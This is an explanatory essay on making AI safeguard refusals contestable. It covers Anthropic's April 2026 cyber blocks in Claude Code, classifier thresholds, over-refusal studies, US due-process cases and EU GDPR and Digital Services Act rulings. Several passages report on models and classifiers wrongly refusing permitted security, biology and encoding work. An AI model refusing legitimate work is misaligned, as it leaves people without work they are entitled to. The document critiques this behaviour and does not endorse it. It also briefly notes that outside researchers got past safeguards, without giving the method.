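# Making automated refusals contestable through written reasons and appeals

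## What an automated refusal is and what contesting it involves

An automated refusal happens when software, with no person looking at the request, decides not to do what the user of an AI service has asked. Companies that offer large language models build such refusals into their products because some people would otherwise use the models to break into computer systems, make biological weapons or do other harm. A safeguard is any automated part of a service that refuses, blocks or limits requests. Safeguards make mistakes, and a wrongful block is a refusal of something that the provider's own policy allows. To contest one, the user needs an appeal, which is a request for review that the provider has a duty to answer. The appeal depends heavily on the rationale, the written reason that the safeguard gives, because nobody can argue well against a reason that is missing, vague or untrue.

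### The Claude Code blocks of April 2026

In April 2026, security researchers using Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, began to see a new error message. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces it in full. Helton had asked for help finding interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically at set moments. According to the message, the request appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy and had "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". The message linked to the policy and to a form for requesting an adjustment under the Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some blocks for users who prove who they are and what work they do. It also listed ways around the block: editing the last message, starting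 a new session, or switching to an older model. Helton filled out the form and a few days later received approval for "dual-use" work, which can serve both attackers and defenders.

Others had received the same message earlier in the month. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 6 April that the researcher Tim Becker received it at every attempt to resume exploit-development sessions. Even a simple follow-up question could fail if something earlier in the conversation had looked suspicious, so researchers had to start again in an empty session. According to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, users filed over 30 reports that month of seemingly harmless content being blocked, including prompts in Russian and material for a cybersecurity lab. That count covers only people who filed a public bug report, and it doesn't show how many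 requests went through without incident.

The blocks were partly a trial. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, it wrote that it would test its new cyber safeguards on less capable models first, and that what it learned would help it work towards a broad release of stronger ones.

### Four decisions that users call "being blocked"

The term "automated refusal" covers at least four kinds of decision, which differ in what makes them, what the user sees and what there is to appeal.

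The model itself may decline a request because of its training, writing the refusal as it would any other answer. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* lists these refusals as standard text responses, with no code to set them apart. The user is often given a reason, but usually no specific rule, and there is usually no record of a decision that a reviewer could pull up. This leaves little to appeal except the model's training, and in practice people rephrase and try again.

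A separate classifier can stop the exchange regardless of what the main model was going to write. A classifier is a model, usually a smaller one, that sorts requests and answers into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that software calling the model directly then receives a policy category and a short explanation. The named categories are cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category. Both fields are empty when the refusal fits none of these. The sample explanation for the cyber category is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", which adds little to the category name. Still, an appeal against a classifier block concerns one request and one yes-or-no decision, which a reviewer could check against the policy. The April message has all the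 signs of such a block.

In a downgrade, a classifier flags the request and the service passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the chat product notifies the user that the model has changed and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a downgrade. Because the user still gets an answer, a downgrade is easy to miss unless the provider announces it. Anthropic at first did not announce some limits on its model Claude Fable 5, and it apologised for this in a statement to Fortune (2026). An appeal would contest the flag that caused the switch, but the product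 offers only a "Send feedback" button for that.

An account ban rests on more than one request. Anthropic's help page for banned users lists repeated violations of the Usage Policy, breaches of the terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported country or region as possible grounds. Users can find an appeal form by logging in with the banned account, and the company's Safeguards team can investigate. Users who have received only a warning can dispute it by email. Of the four decisions, the ban is the only one that Anthropic lets everyone affected appeal.

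OpenAI has similar measures. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company reserves the right to block output, route prompts to less capable models or escalate a case for enforcement. For ordinary ChatGPT users, OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists warnings, blocked replies and bans, but mentions an appeal only for people who build GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can share.

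### Why safeguards block legitimate requests

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the service blocks everything above a threshold. Suppose the score is the probability *p* that the request is harmful, and let *M* be the loss from allowing a harmful request and *B* the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected loss whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, so the best threshold is *B*/(*B* + *M*). If a provider considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 percent, and the provider should block a request that is 98 percent likely to be harmless.

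This is worse for honest users because attacks are rare. If a thousand out of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that blocks 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest will stop 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91 percent of its blocks will be wrong. These figures are invented, but any accurate classifier used to detect something rare will show the same pattern.

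Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign. It calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

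A better classifier can reduce wrongful blocks without letting more harm through, whereas moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related downgrades fell by about 85 percent in testing. The company says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no figure for how often it does.

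Even if safeguards rarely trigger on average, they may make a model useless to some users, such as virologists. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

Because of the safety margin, a classifier can work as its makers intended and still wrongly block a request that the policy allows. An appeal against such a block will succeed if the reviewer checks the request against the policy, but fail if the reviewer checks only whether the classifier worked as designed.

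No threshold can separate legitimate requests from harmful ones when both use the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from somebody patching a program or preparing to attack it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the AI models refused 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 30.5 percent for prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent for the rest. But a statistical model that used only the presence of attack vocabulary and of claims to authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance (0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while one that used a numerical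 representation of the whole prompt's meaning reached 0.83. The AI models seem to refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, as a defender's questions naturally are.

The rates are out of date because the models are from 2024, and they are somewhat high because Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic answers as refusals. The ambiguity they describe still exists.

Other wrongful blocks come from how a text looks. Attackers sometimes encode a request to hide it, and Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that encoded strings, and even the identifiers that git gives to saved versions of code, can trigger filters meant to catch content about weapons of mass destruction. In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes a block that occurred while the model was converting about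 160 files from one text encoding to another. The user had no way of knowing whether the encodings or something in one of the files had triggered it.

### The parts of a contestable decision

A decision is contestable when the person affected can find out about it, understand it, respond to it, have it reviewed and get any mistake corrected. The April block met some of these conditions.

| Part | What it requires | The Claude Code block of April 2026 |
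|---|---|---|
| Notice | The user learns that there was a decision, what made it and under which rule | Mostly present: the message announced a block and named the policy, but not the system that applied it |
| Reason | The user learns what in the request led to the decision | Barely present: "violative cyber content", with no pointer to the offending words |
| Chance to answer | The user can put their side of this case | Partly present: the form asked how the person uses Claude, not about the request |
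| Review | Someone with the power to change the outcome looks again | Absent for the block; Anthropic reviewed Helton's application instead |
| Remedy | A successful challenge undoes the decision or its effects | Partly present: Helton gained access for later work, with no ruling on the original request |

Users who reached the same model through another company's product could get less help. In *Cyber blocks*, also on the Cursor forum, a user quotes a version of the message that ends by advising users to try a less sensitive prompt. This user found the form anyway, but Anthropic said the request had to go through Cursor. Cursor's staff were still working on it.

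Anthropic has since added a way for users it has already approved to dispute a single block. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says that these users may still have legitimate work blocked and offers them a form to report or appeal a block. An Anthropic email of September 2026, which Fintable (2026) posted, goes further by promising that a team "will review the specific block". The email does not promise a reply or a reversal, so what it offers falls somewhat short of a full appeal.

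### Three different complaints

People who contest a refusal may be making any of three complaints, and an answer to one is often no use for the others.

"The system misread my request" is a complaint about fact. The user accepts the rule but says the request does not fall under it, as with the file encodings. The reviewer needs to see the request and any other input the classifier received, and can settle the matter by comparing them with the policy. The user should not have to prove their identity.

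"The rule is wrong" is a complaint about policy. According to PiunikaWeb, Becker argued that real attackers run models on their own machines, so blocks of this kind mainly affect the people who defend systems. Some attackers may not be able to do that, but even if the argument is right, a reviewer whose job is to apply the rule cannot act on it. Only the people who write the rules can, and they will want evidence from many cases. The change to Fable 5's biology safeguards was a policy change of this kind, and it helped many users at once without anyone having to win an appeal.

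A user who says "the rule should not apply to me" is asking for an exemption. The user accepts that the request looks dangerous and that the rule is reasonable, but has a legitimate job that requires the work. The request cannot prove this, and mentioning authorisation in the prompt may even make a refusal more likely. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 21.8 percent of prompts that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6 percent of the others. When they removed the mention, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7 percent. Attackers also claim to be authorised, so a provider that wants to grant exemptions has to collect evidence outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks applicants for identity details and a description of their security work.

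It is hard to say which complaint Helton had, because the message gave too little detail. The classifier may have misread a question about git hooks that was harmless configuration work. But Helton writes as someone familiar with red-team work, which means attacking a system with permission in order to test it, and scripts that run automatically are of obvious interest to an attacker. The rule may therefore have applied, and an exemption may have been the right answer. The message's form was only for requesting exemptions, so a user with 160 badly encoded files would have had to apply for clearance as a security professional to convert them.

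## Deciding how much process a refusal deserves

The user with 160 badly encoded files needed a way to report that the filter had misread them. Whether the provider also owes that user a human reviewer, a deadline and a written decision depends on how much the block harmed the user and how much the review would cost. Lawyers use "due process" to mean the procedure a decision-maker owes the people its decisions affect. The main American test of how much process is enough comes from two cases about people who stood to lose government benefits.

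### How the Supreme Court weighs process against cost

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents on public assistance. When a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that someone no longer qualified, the city sent a letter with its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could add a written statement. The recipient could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

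The Court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping payments. Recipients had to be able to speak in person and question the witnesses against them. The official deciding the case could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to state the reasons and the evidence, but did not have to write a full legal opinion. The deciding factor was that a mistake could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court accepted that hearings cost money and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people to whom it owed nothing, including frauds.

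The opinion also notes an exception. Officials may act first and hold the hearing later when delay threatens the public and the private interest matters less, as when they seize food unfit to eat. Safeguards on AI models resemble this exception more than the main rule. If a provider carried out every disputed request until a reviewer had ruled on it, an attacker would have the answer before the ruling, and the provider could not take it back. An appeal will therefore nearly always come after the refusal, and the remaining questions are how soon it comes and how thorough it is.

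Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out a general test. Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. To decide whether he should have had one, the Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the additional safeguards would require.

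The Court gave no formula, but the core of its comparison can be written as one. Suppose a safeguard lowers the probability of a wrong decision from *p*₀ to *p*₁, a wrong decision causes the person a loss *L*, and the safeguard costs *C* per case. The safeguard is worth having when (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* is greater than *C*. A high error rate therefore justifies an appeal only if the appeal corrects enough errors, and those errors are harmful enough, to outweigh its cost.

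The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty, and that a family that fell below subsistence could get other aid. The decision to end benefits rested mostly on doctors' reports, which suit a written review. If he won later, he would receive back pay, although the Court conceded that a final decision took more than a year. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the assumption of limited hardship speculative. A lender had foreclosed on the Eldridge home, and the family was sleeping in one bed. The majority answered, in effect, that procedures have to suit the usual case and that some people will suffer more than most.

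Even so, Eldridge got more than most blocked users do. Before stopping his benefits, the agency wrote to him that, among other things, the movement of his back was no longer seriously restricted. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back. He could answer the agency directly because its reason was specific, and the Court relied on this exchange of reasons and evidence when it held that a hearing could wait until after the benefits stopped. A user whose refusal cites only "violative cyber content" has no specific reason to answer.

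### Extending due process to software and to companies

By 2008, American states were using computer systems that cut off benefits with little or no explanation, and some of the systems kept no record of the rules they had applied. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron proposed that each system produce an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind every step of a decision. Hearing officers would receive training about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer, and would explain in detail any reliance on that answer. Agencies would test the software on invented cases before launch and whenever the policy changed, and would usually publish the code.

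The audit trail is the hardest of these to apply to AI refusals. The systems Citron described followed rules that programmers had written, so a log could list the rule applied at each step. A classifier learns from examples instead. Its log can record the request, the score, the threshold and the classifier version, which lets a reviewer reconstruct what happened but not explain why the score was high.

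Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that people should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern whole systems. They would extend this right to decisions by private companies, and warn that poor notice and transparency can make a meaningful challenge impossible. One existing scheme they examine is the American law on disputed credit-card charges. Card companies handle many of these disputes, so private appeals over small decisions are at least feasible. But a disputed charge involves a sum of money and a merchant who can supply records, while someone reviewing a refused prompt may have only the prompt.

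Due process under the US Constitution limits governments, so it does not bind a private AI company that refuses a prompt. Some statutes impose comparable duties on companies, but otherwise a provider that follows the three factors does so by choice.

One argument for borrowing due process principles is that private power can do damage similar to that of government power. Citron and Richards, writing about digital speech, start from a distrust of power "both public and private" and draw some of their principles from due process. A ban by a model's provider may be harder on someone whose job depends on the model than many government decisions would be.

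The Cato Institute (2024), by contrast, describes social media content policies as rules that organisations use to create the spaces they prefer, and that the First Amendment protects. It argues that companies need policies they can apply consistently to billions of items, and that government regulation generally undermines this. These are objections to government compulsion, so a company could still choose to offer appeals to reduce its mistakes.

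A more awkward difference is that people in the benefit cases had a legal right to benefits if they qualified. An AI user has a contract that may let the provider block output, and can often ask a competitor's system the same question. In *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court also warned against the "wholesale transplantation" of courtroom procedure even to government agencies. It makes sense for a company to use the three factors without adopting courtroom procedure.

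### A trivia question, a security incident and an account ban

Suppose a filter refuses a quiz question about the poison that supposedly killed the emperor Claudius. The user loses a minute, then rephrases the question or looks it up. The filter may well be wrong, but having a reviewer reverse the refusal six hours later wouldn't help the user. This user needs only a notice that a filter stopped the request and a quick way to report the mistake. The provider can then review the reports in bulk for patterns.

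Suppose that attackers are inside a hospital's network, and an analyst pastes a suspicious script into the model and asks what it does. A block could delay the hospital's urgent response by hours. Both Supreme Court opinions require a hearing "at a meaningful time", and for this analyst a reply the next day would be too late. The refusals that Campbell and colleagues' student defenders met suggest that the risk of error is also considerable. But an attacker can tell the same urgent story, and a reviewer with ten minutes to decide would probably be unable to check it. An emergency appeal open to everyone would be expensive and would probably release some harmful answers.

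It would be better to do most of the checking before the incident. If the hospital joins a verification programme when nobody is in a hurry, the provider can offer fast appeals to verified users because they are a much smaller group. In the meantime, a downgrade would leave the analyst with a weaker model instead of no model.

An account ban affects every later request until somebody lifts it. It also implies that the user did something wrong, and the user may know facts that change what the evidence means, such as that their password was stolen or that the requests were for a research project. A service should have far fewer bans than blocked requests, so it may be practical to spend even an hour reviewing each appeal.

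A ban deserves something close to the procedure required in *Goldberg*: notice of the conduct at issue, reasons, a chance to answer, and a reviewer who had no part in the ban. The user can usually answer in writing. The Court required oral hearings partly because many welfare recipients could not write effectively, which is less often a problem among people who use a service by typing. For minor violations, the provider can warn first and ban later. If it suspects that a user is working on a weapon, it has good reason to suspend the account immediately and hear from the user afterwards.

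The provider often cannot tell how much is at stake in a particular block. The quiz player and the hospital analyst may both appear as anonymous accounts asking about something dangerous, and most people would mark their appeal as urgent if the form let them. So the amount of process has to depend on things the provider can see, such as the type of decision, the policy category and whether the account is verified.

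### What human review would cost

As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day and blocks 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000. A tenth of those blocks, or 1,000, are wrong. If users appeal 5 percent of the blocks, the provider receives 500 appeals a day. At six minutes each, these take 50 hours to review, which is the work of about eight people reviewing for six hours a day.

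Review hours equal the number of requests multiplied by the share blocked, the share of those appealed and the time per review. Doubling any of these doubles the total, and several can easily rise together.

| Change from the base case | Appeals a day | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 50 |
| 1 billion requests a day | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% of requests blocked | 5,000 | 500 |
| 20% of blocked users appeal | 2,000 | 200 |
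| 30 minutes per review | 500 | 250 |
| 1% blocked, 20% appeal and 30 minutes per review | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The last row is plausible for a cautious new classifier with an easy appeal button and technical material to review. Six minutes may be enough to review a quiz question, but it is hardly enough for a long programming session where the offending text could be in any of a hundred files.

The share of blocks that are wrong affects how many wrongful blocks reviewers can correct, but not how much work they have. If wrongly blocked users are no likelier to appeal than rightly blocked ones, only 50 of the 500 appeals in the base case concern a wrongful block. Even perfect reviewers would then spend an hour per correction and leave 950 of the day's 1,000 wrongful blocks in place. At 60 dollars an hour, also an invented figure, each correction costs 60 dollars. That is far too much to spend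 on a trivia question but a low price for restoring an account that somebody needs for work.

If nine in ten blocks were wrong, as can happen when attacks are rare, the same 50 hours would correct 450 blocks at under 7 dollars each. Each correction also takes less time if users appeal mainly when they have a good case. If 200 of the 500 appeals were justified, each correction would take 15 minutes.

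All of this assumes that reviewers are right. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. In that case, *p*₁ is higher than *p*₀, and the provider pays for review that makes its decisions worse.

### Whether individual appeals can govern mass decisions

Even in the better of these cases, most wrongful blocks stay in place. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, uses social media to make a broader argument against relying on individual appeals. Douek argues that moderation at this scale and speed is more than the sum of individual rulings. Companies make the most important choices when they design their systems, and reviewing posts one by one doesn't change those choices. Yet Douek says regulators and scholars picture moderation as a kind of court system,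 in which moderators apply rules to one post after another and users appeal mistakes, so they try to make platforms accountable by giving users more procedural rights. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre" and wants lawmakers to regulate the design choices directly.

Some error is also unavoidable. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes enforcing rules at such a scale as a matter of probability. Anthropic deliberately built some error into its safety margin for Fable 5, and a user who wins an appeal gets one request through, but the margin doesn't change.

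Individual appeals are also a poor way to detect unequal treatment. Griffin (2023), in *Rethinking rights in social media governance*, argues that a framework of individual rights cannot adequately address problems such as discriminatory moderation. If a filter blocked Russian prompts twice as often as English ones, each Russian speaker would see only their own blocks, and someone would have to compare the rates to find the disparity. Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, is sceptical of procedure for a different reason, and likens the EU's plans for moderation to the map in Borges's story that is as large as the territory it depicts.

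One reply to Douek is that people are owed an answer whether or not appeals lower the error rate. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off. This argument is strong for a ban, where a particular person is accused of misconduct, but weak for the quiz question, where no basic right is at stake and the user would probably prefer a lower error rate.

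Appeals can also help a provider find faults that affect many people. Citron points out that the *Mathews* test, applied to a single case, counts the whole cost of investigating a computer system but only a tiny part of the benefit, because a repair improves every later decision at almost no extra cost. In the illustrative service, suppose an appeal prompts a 100-hour investigation, which finds that the filter wrongly flags git's identifiers as encoded weapons content. If this fault causes 2 percent of the wrongful blocks, repairing it prevents 20 a day, or 7,300 in a year, for less than a minute of work each, compared with an hour each to correct them one at a time. Repairing a learned classifier may require retraining and may cause new errors elsewhere, but Anthropic's retrained biology classifier shows how much one change can achieve.

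Without complaints, a provider may never look for such faults. In Citron's example of the American "No Fly" list, officials might well study and fix the matching program if a terrorist got onto a plane, but probably nobody would if it flagged a four-year-old. AI providers face a similar imbalance, because a harmful answer can cause a public scandal, while usually only the user notices a wrongful block. Complaints matter more here than in Douek's own example, because outsiders can see some of what a social network removes or leaves up, whereas a refused prompt is private.

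Douek's side can answer that an audit would find the same faults without waiting for complaints. This is a strong answer in the base case, because reviewers who spent their 50 hours on 500 randomly chosen blocks would also find about 50 wrongful ones, and would learn the overall error rate. Appeals can do better only if users contribute something that the auditors lack.

An auditor who reads a hospital analyst's prompt without knowing who sent it may well decide that the block was correct. A larger sample would not help, because the missing fact is outside the conversation. In disability benefit appeals, claimants could also submit new evidence, and roughly 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases involved fresh medical examinations. This is one reason the U.S. Supreme Court gave limited weight to reversal rates, which ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent depending on which decisions were counted. A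 reversal could mean that the agency had made a mistake or that it had since learned something new. The same problem affects any estimate of a safeguard's error rate based on its appeals.

Appeals also miss some errors, because the people who bring them are not typical. *Goldberg* quotes two scholars of the welfare system who thought that an appeal takes "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" that few dependent people have. A security professional who knows about the appeal form will use it, but a student who takes the refusal as a reprimand probably won't, so only an audit will find that the student was blocked.

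In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) objects to treating the two approaches as alternatives. Individual decisions are part of the system Douek wants to study, and Klonick fears that setting them aside would endanger procedural protections that took years to win. Klonick is right that a provider needs both, but the provider still has to divide limited reviewer time between them. For ordinary blocks, most of that time should probably go to audits and to investigating clusters of reports. Individual review is worth the time for bans and for verified users, whose losses are larger and who are more likely to know something the reviewer doesn't.

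## Finding out what the law requires

For some automated decisions, the law already requires reasons, human review or both, so a provider isn't always free to divide its reviewers' time as it likes. The most developed rules are European, and legislators wrote nearly all of them for other decisions, such as refused loans and deleted posts.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

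A company may automate such a decision only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Together these rights amount to an appeal, although Article 22 sets no deadline for it.

Article 15(1)(h) also gives someone subject to such a decision the right to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and information about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

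Prompts stored under a named person's account are normally personal data, and a classifier that blocks them without human review makes an automated decision. The hard condition to meet under Article 22 is that the decision must significantly affect the person whose data the system processed. A refused quiz question clearly falls short. The hospital analyst's case is less clear than it seems, because most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. Article 22 also protects only human beings, so a company whose software calls a model directly has no rights of its own under it.

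### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations, but recital 71 lists them among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves, so scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to an explanation.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the regulation does not give people a right to have an automated decision explained. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. The European Parliament's draft had listed an explanation of the decision among the binding safeguards, but the final law kept it only in the recital, which suggested that legislators had deliberately removed it from those safeguards. Article 15 refers to "envisaged"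 consequences, which Wachter and her colleagues took to mean information about the system's general functioning. On this reading, a lender could comply by saying that it considers income, debts and payment history.

Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person affected, who usually has no technical training and needs it to use other rights, including the right to contest. They also thought the distinction between system and decision was less sharp than it looked. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a good enough account of its logic, combined with the person's data, explains the individual result.

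The disagreement matters because a general description does little to help an applicant appeal. An applicant who learns only that the lender considers income cannot discover that the lender recorded the wrong income.

The EU Court of Justice has since ruled on two credit cases. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could not find out how the score was calculated, because the lender would not know and the agency would not have to tell them. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so such a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the person never objects.

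In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court explained in more detail what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers part of the answer a trade secret has to show that part to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

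This is much closer to Selbst and Powles's view than to their opponents'. Still, the right under Article 15(1)(h) clearly applies only where Article 22 does, so a person who was not significantly affected by the decision may have no right to an explanation.

The words "actually applied" rule out explaining a safeguard's refusal with a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. A bare category such as "violative cyber content" would probably also be too vague to comply. A provider could object that a fuller answer would help attackers rewrite their requests. The Court's procedure for trade secrets would probably work for that objection too, because a judge can examine the details without the user seeing them.

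### When human review is more than symbolic

A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision. European data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that this person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023 to cases involving drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that the decisions were not fully automated because a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this argument in 2021. The appeal court rejected it, finding that Uber had not shown the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge and that their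 involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber therefore had to explain the deactivations. The court also thought it disproportionate for Uber to withhold the explanation as a trade secret, given how seriously the decisions had affected the drivers.

In the Ola case, software deducted money from drivers' earnings and scored the drivers' probability of fraud. The court treated both as automated decisions that Ola had to explain.

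Under these rulings, a company that relies on human review has to prove that the review was real. For account bans, a provider would need records of who reviewed the case, what material they saw, whether they could overrule the software and how often they did. If reviewers see only a classifier's label and uphold nearly every ban in seconds, a court could find their role symbolic. Under *SCHUFA*, it could also treat the classifier's score itself as the automated decision, because the staff draw strongly on it.

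An automated refusal is still an automated decision if a person reviews it afterwards. Article 22 requires human review as one of several safeguards when the decision is significant enough. A provider has more choice with bans, since a person can often examine the case before the ban takes effect.

### Reasons, complaints and outside review under the Digital Services Act

The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2022) regulates companies that transmit or store what their users provide. Its appeal rules, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, do not depend on how badly a decision affects the user. In *Fair Moderation Process*, Husovec (2024) describes the Act as "due process regulation for companies". The Act imposes more duties on services that are larger or more directly involved with the content. A company that only carries traffic must disclose its moderation rules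 and apply them fairly, but need not justify each decision or hear appeals.

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. They have to send a statement of reasons when they restrict a user because the information that the user provided is illegal or breaks their terms. The duty covers four kinds of restriction:

- hiding, demoting or removing particular items;
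- stopping payments;
- suspending or ending the service, in whole or in part;
- suspending or closing the account.

As Husovec notes, this list is exhaustive. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, name the rule, explain why the content breaks it and tell the user how to challenge the decision. It must also be specific enough for the user to do so effectively. The Claude Code message of April 2026 would probably fail this standard if Article 17 applied.

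Article 20 binds only online platforms, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as hosts that also make users' information available to the public, such as social networks and app stores. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was wrong, and give reasons for the outcome. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise this process, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. Supervising the process requires less of staff than deciding each complaint, so software can probably do much of the complaint handling.

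Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind the platform. The user pays little or nothing, and a platform that loses has to pay the body's fees and refund the user's costs. Husovec sees this as an incentive for platforms to decide correctly in the first place. Ninety days is far too long for someone who needs an answer from a chatbot, but the process could help someone who has lost an account.

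The Act provides the same complaint procedure for a deleted comment and a closed account. Husovec agrees, to a limited extent, with Douek's suggestion that the strength of the procedure should depend on the severity of the decision, with highly structured procedures for account terminations and lighter ones for labels on sensitive content. The three-factor test in *Mathews* also supports this approach.

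### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, used both laws against the social network X. In October 2023 he posted a link to a news article about criticism of EU plans to scan private chats for child abuse images. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's automatic detection system flagged it, and X temporarily restricted his account without telling him.

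Mekić sued X without a lawyer for breach of the Digital Services Act, using the EU's small claims procedure (Amsterdam District Court, 2024). He claimed $1.87 for the time his paid account was restricted. X objected that the case was too complex for this procedure and could cost it much more if it influenced other cases. The court disagreed. It held that X had breached Article 17 by silently hiding the account from search suggestions, and Article 12 by failing to give users a single point of contact (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes that this was the first ruling on the duty to state reasons and the first award of damages under the Act.

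In the separate GDPR case, Mekić wanted to know how the system had reached its decision. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the court ordered X to disclose the factors it had considered, along with reputation scores, labels and information from an internal system called Guano, which records all monitoring actions on an account. X had a month to comply and faced a penalty of 4,000 euros for each day after that. X gave Mekić some information and appealed.

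In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also ruled for Mekić. According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), X had given him only about 10 percent of his data, saying the rest might contain company secrets. The court again ordered full access, with the same daily penalty.

The Digital Services Act required X to give Mekić a statement of reasons when it imposed the restriction, without his asking. The GDPR entitled him to more information about how the system worked, but he had to request it and was still in court two and a half years later, long after the restriction had ended. An AI user could similarly request any flags or scores that the provider stores against their account. The general right of access in Article 15 covers personal data whether or not a decision was significant, although a provider can object that disclosure would harm others or reveal secrets.

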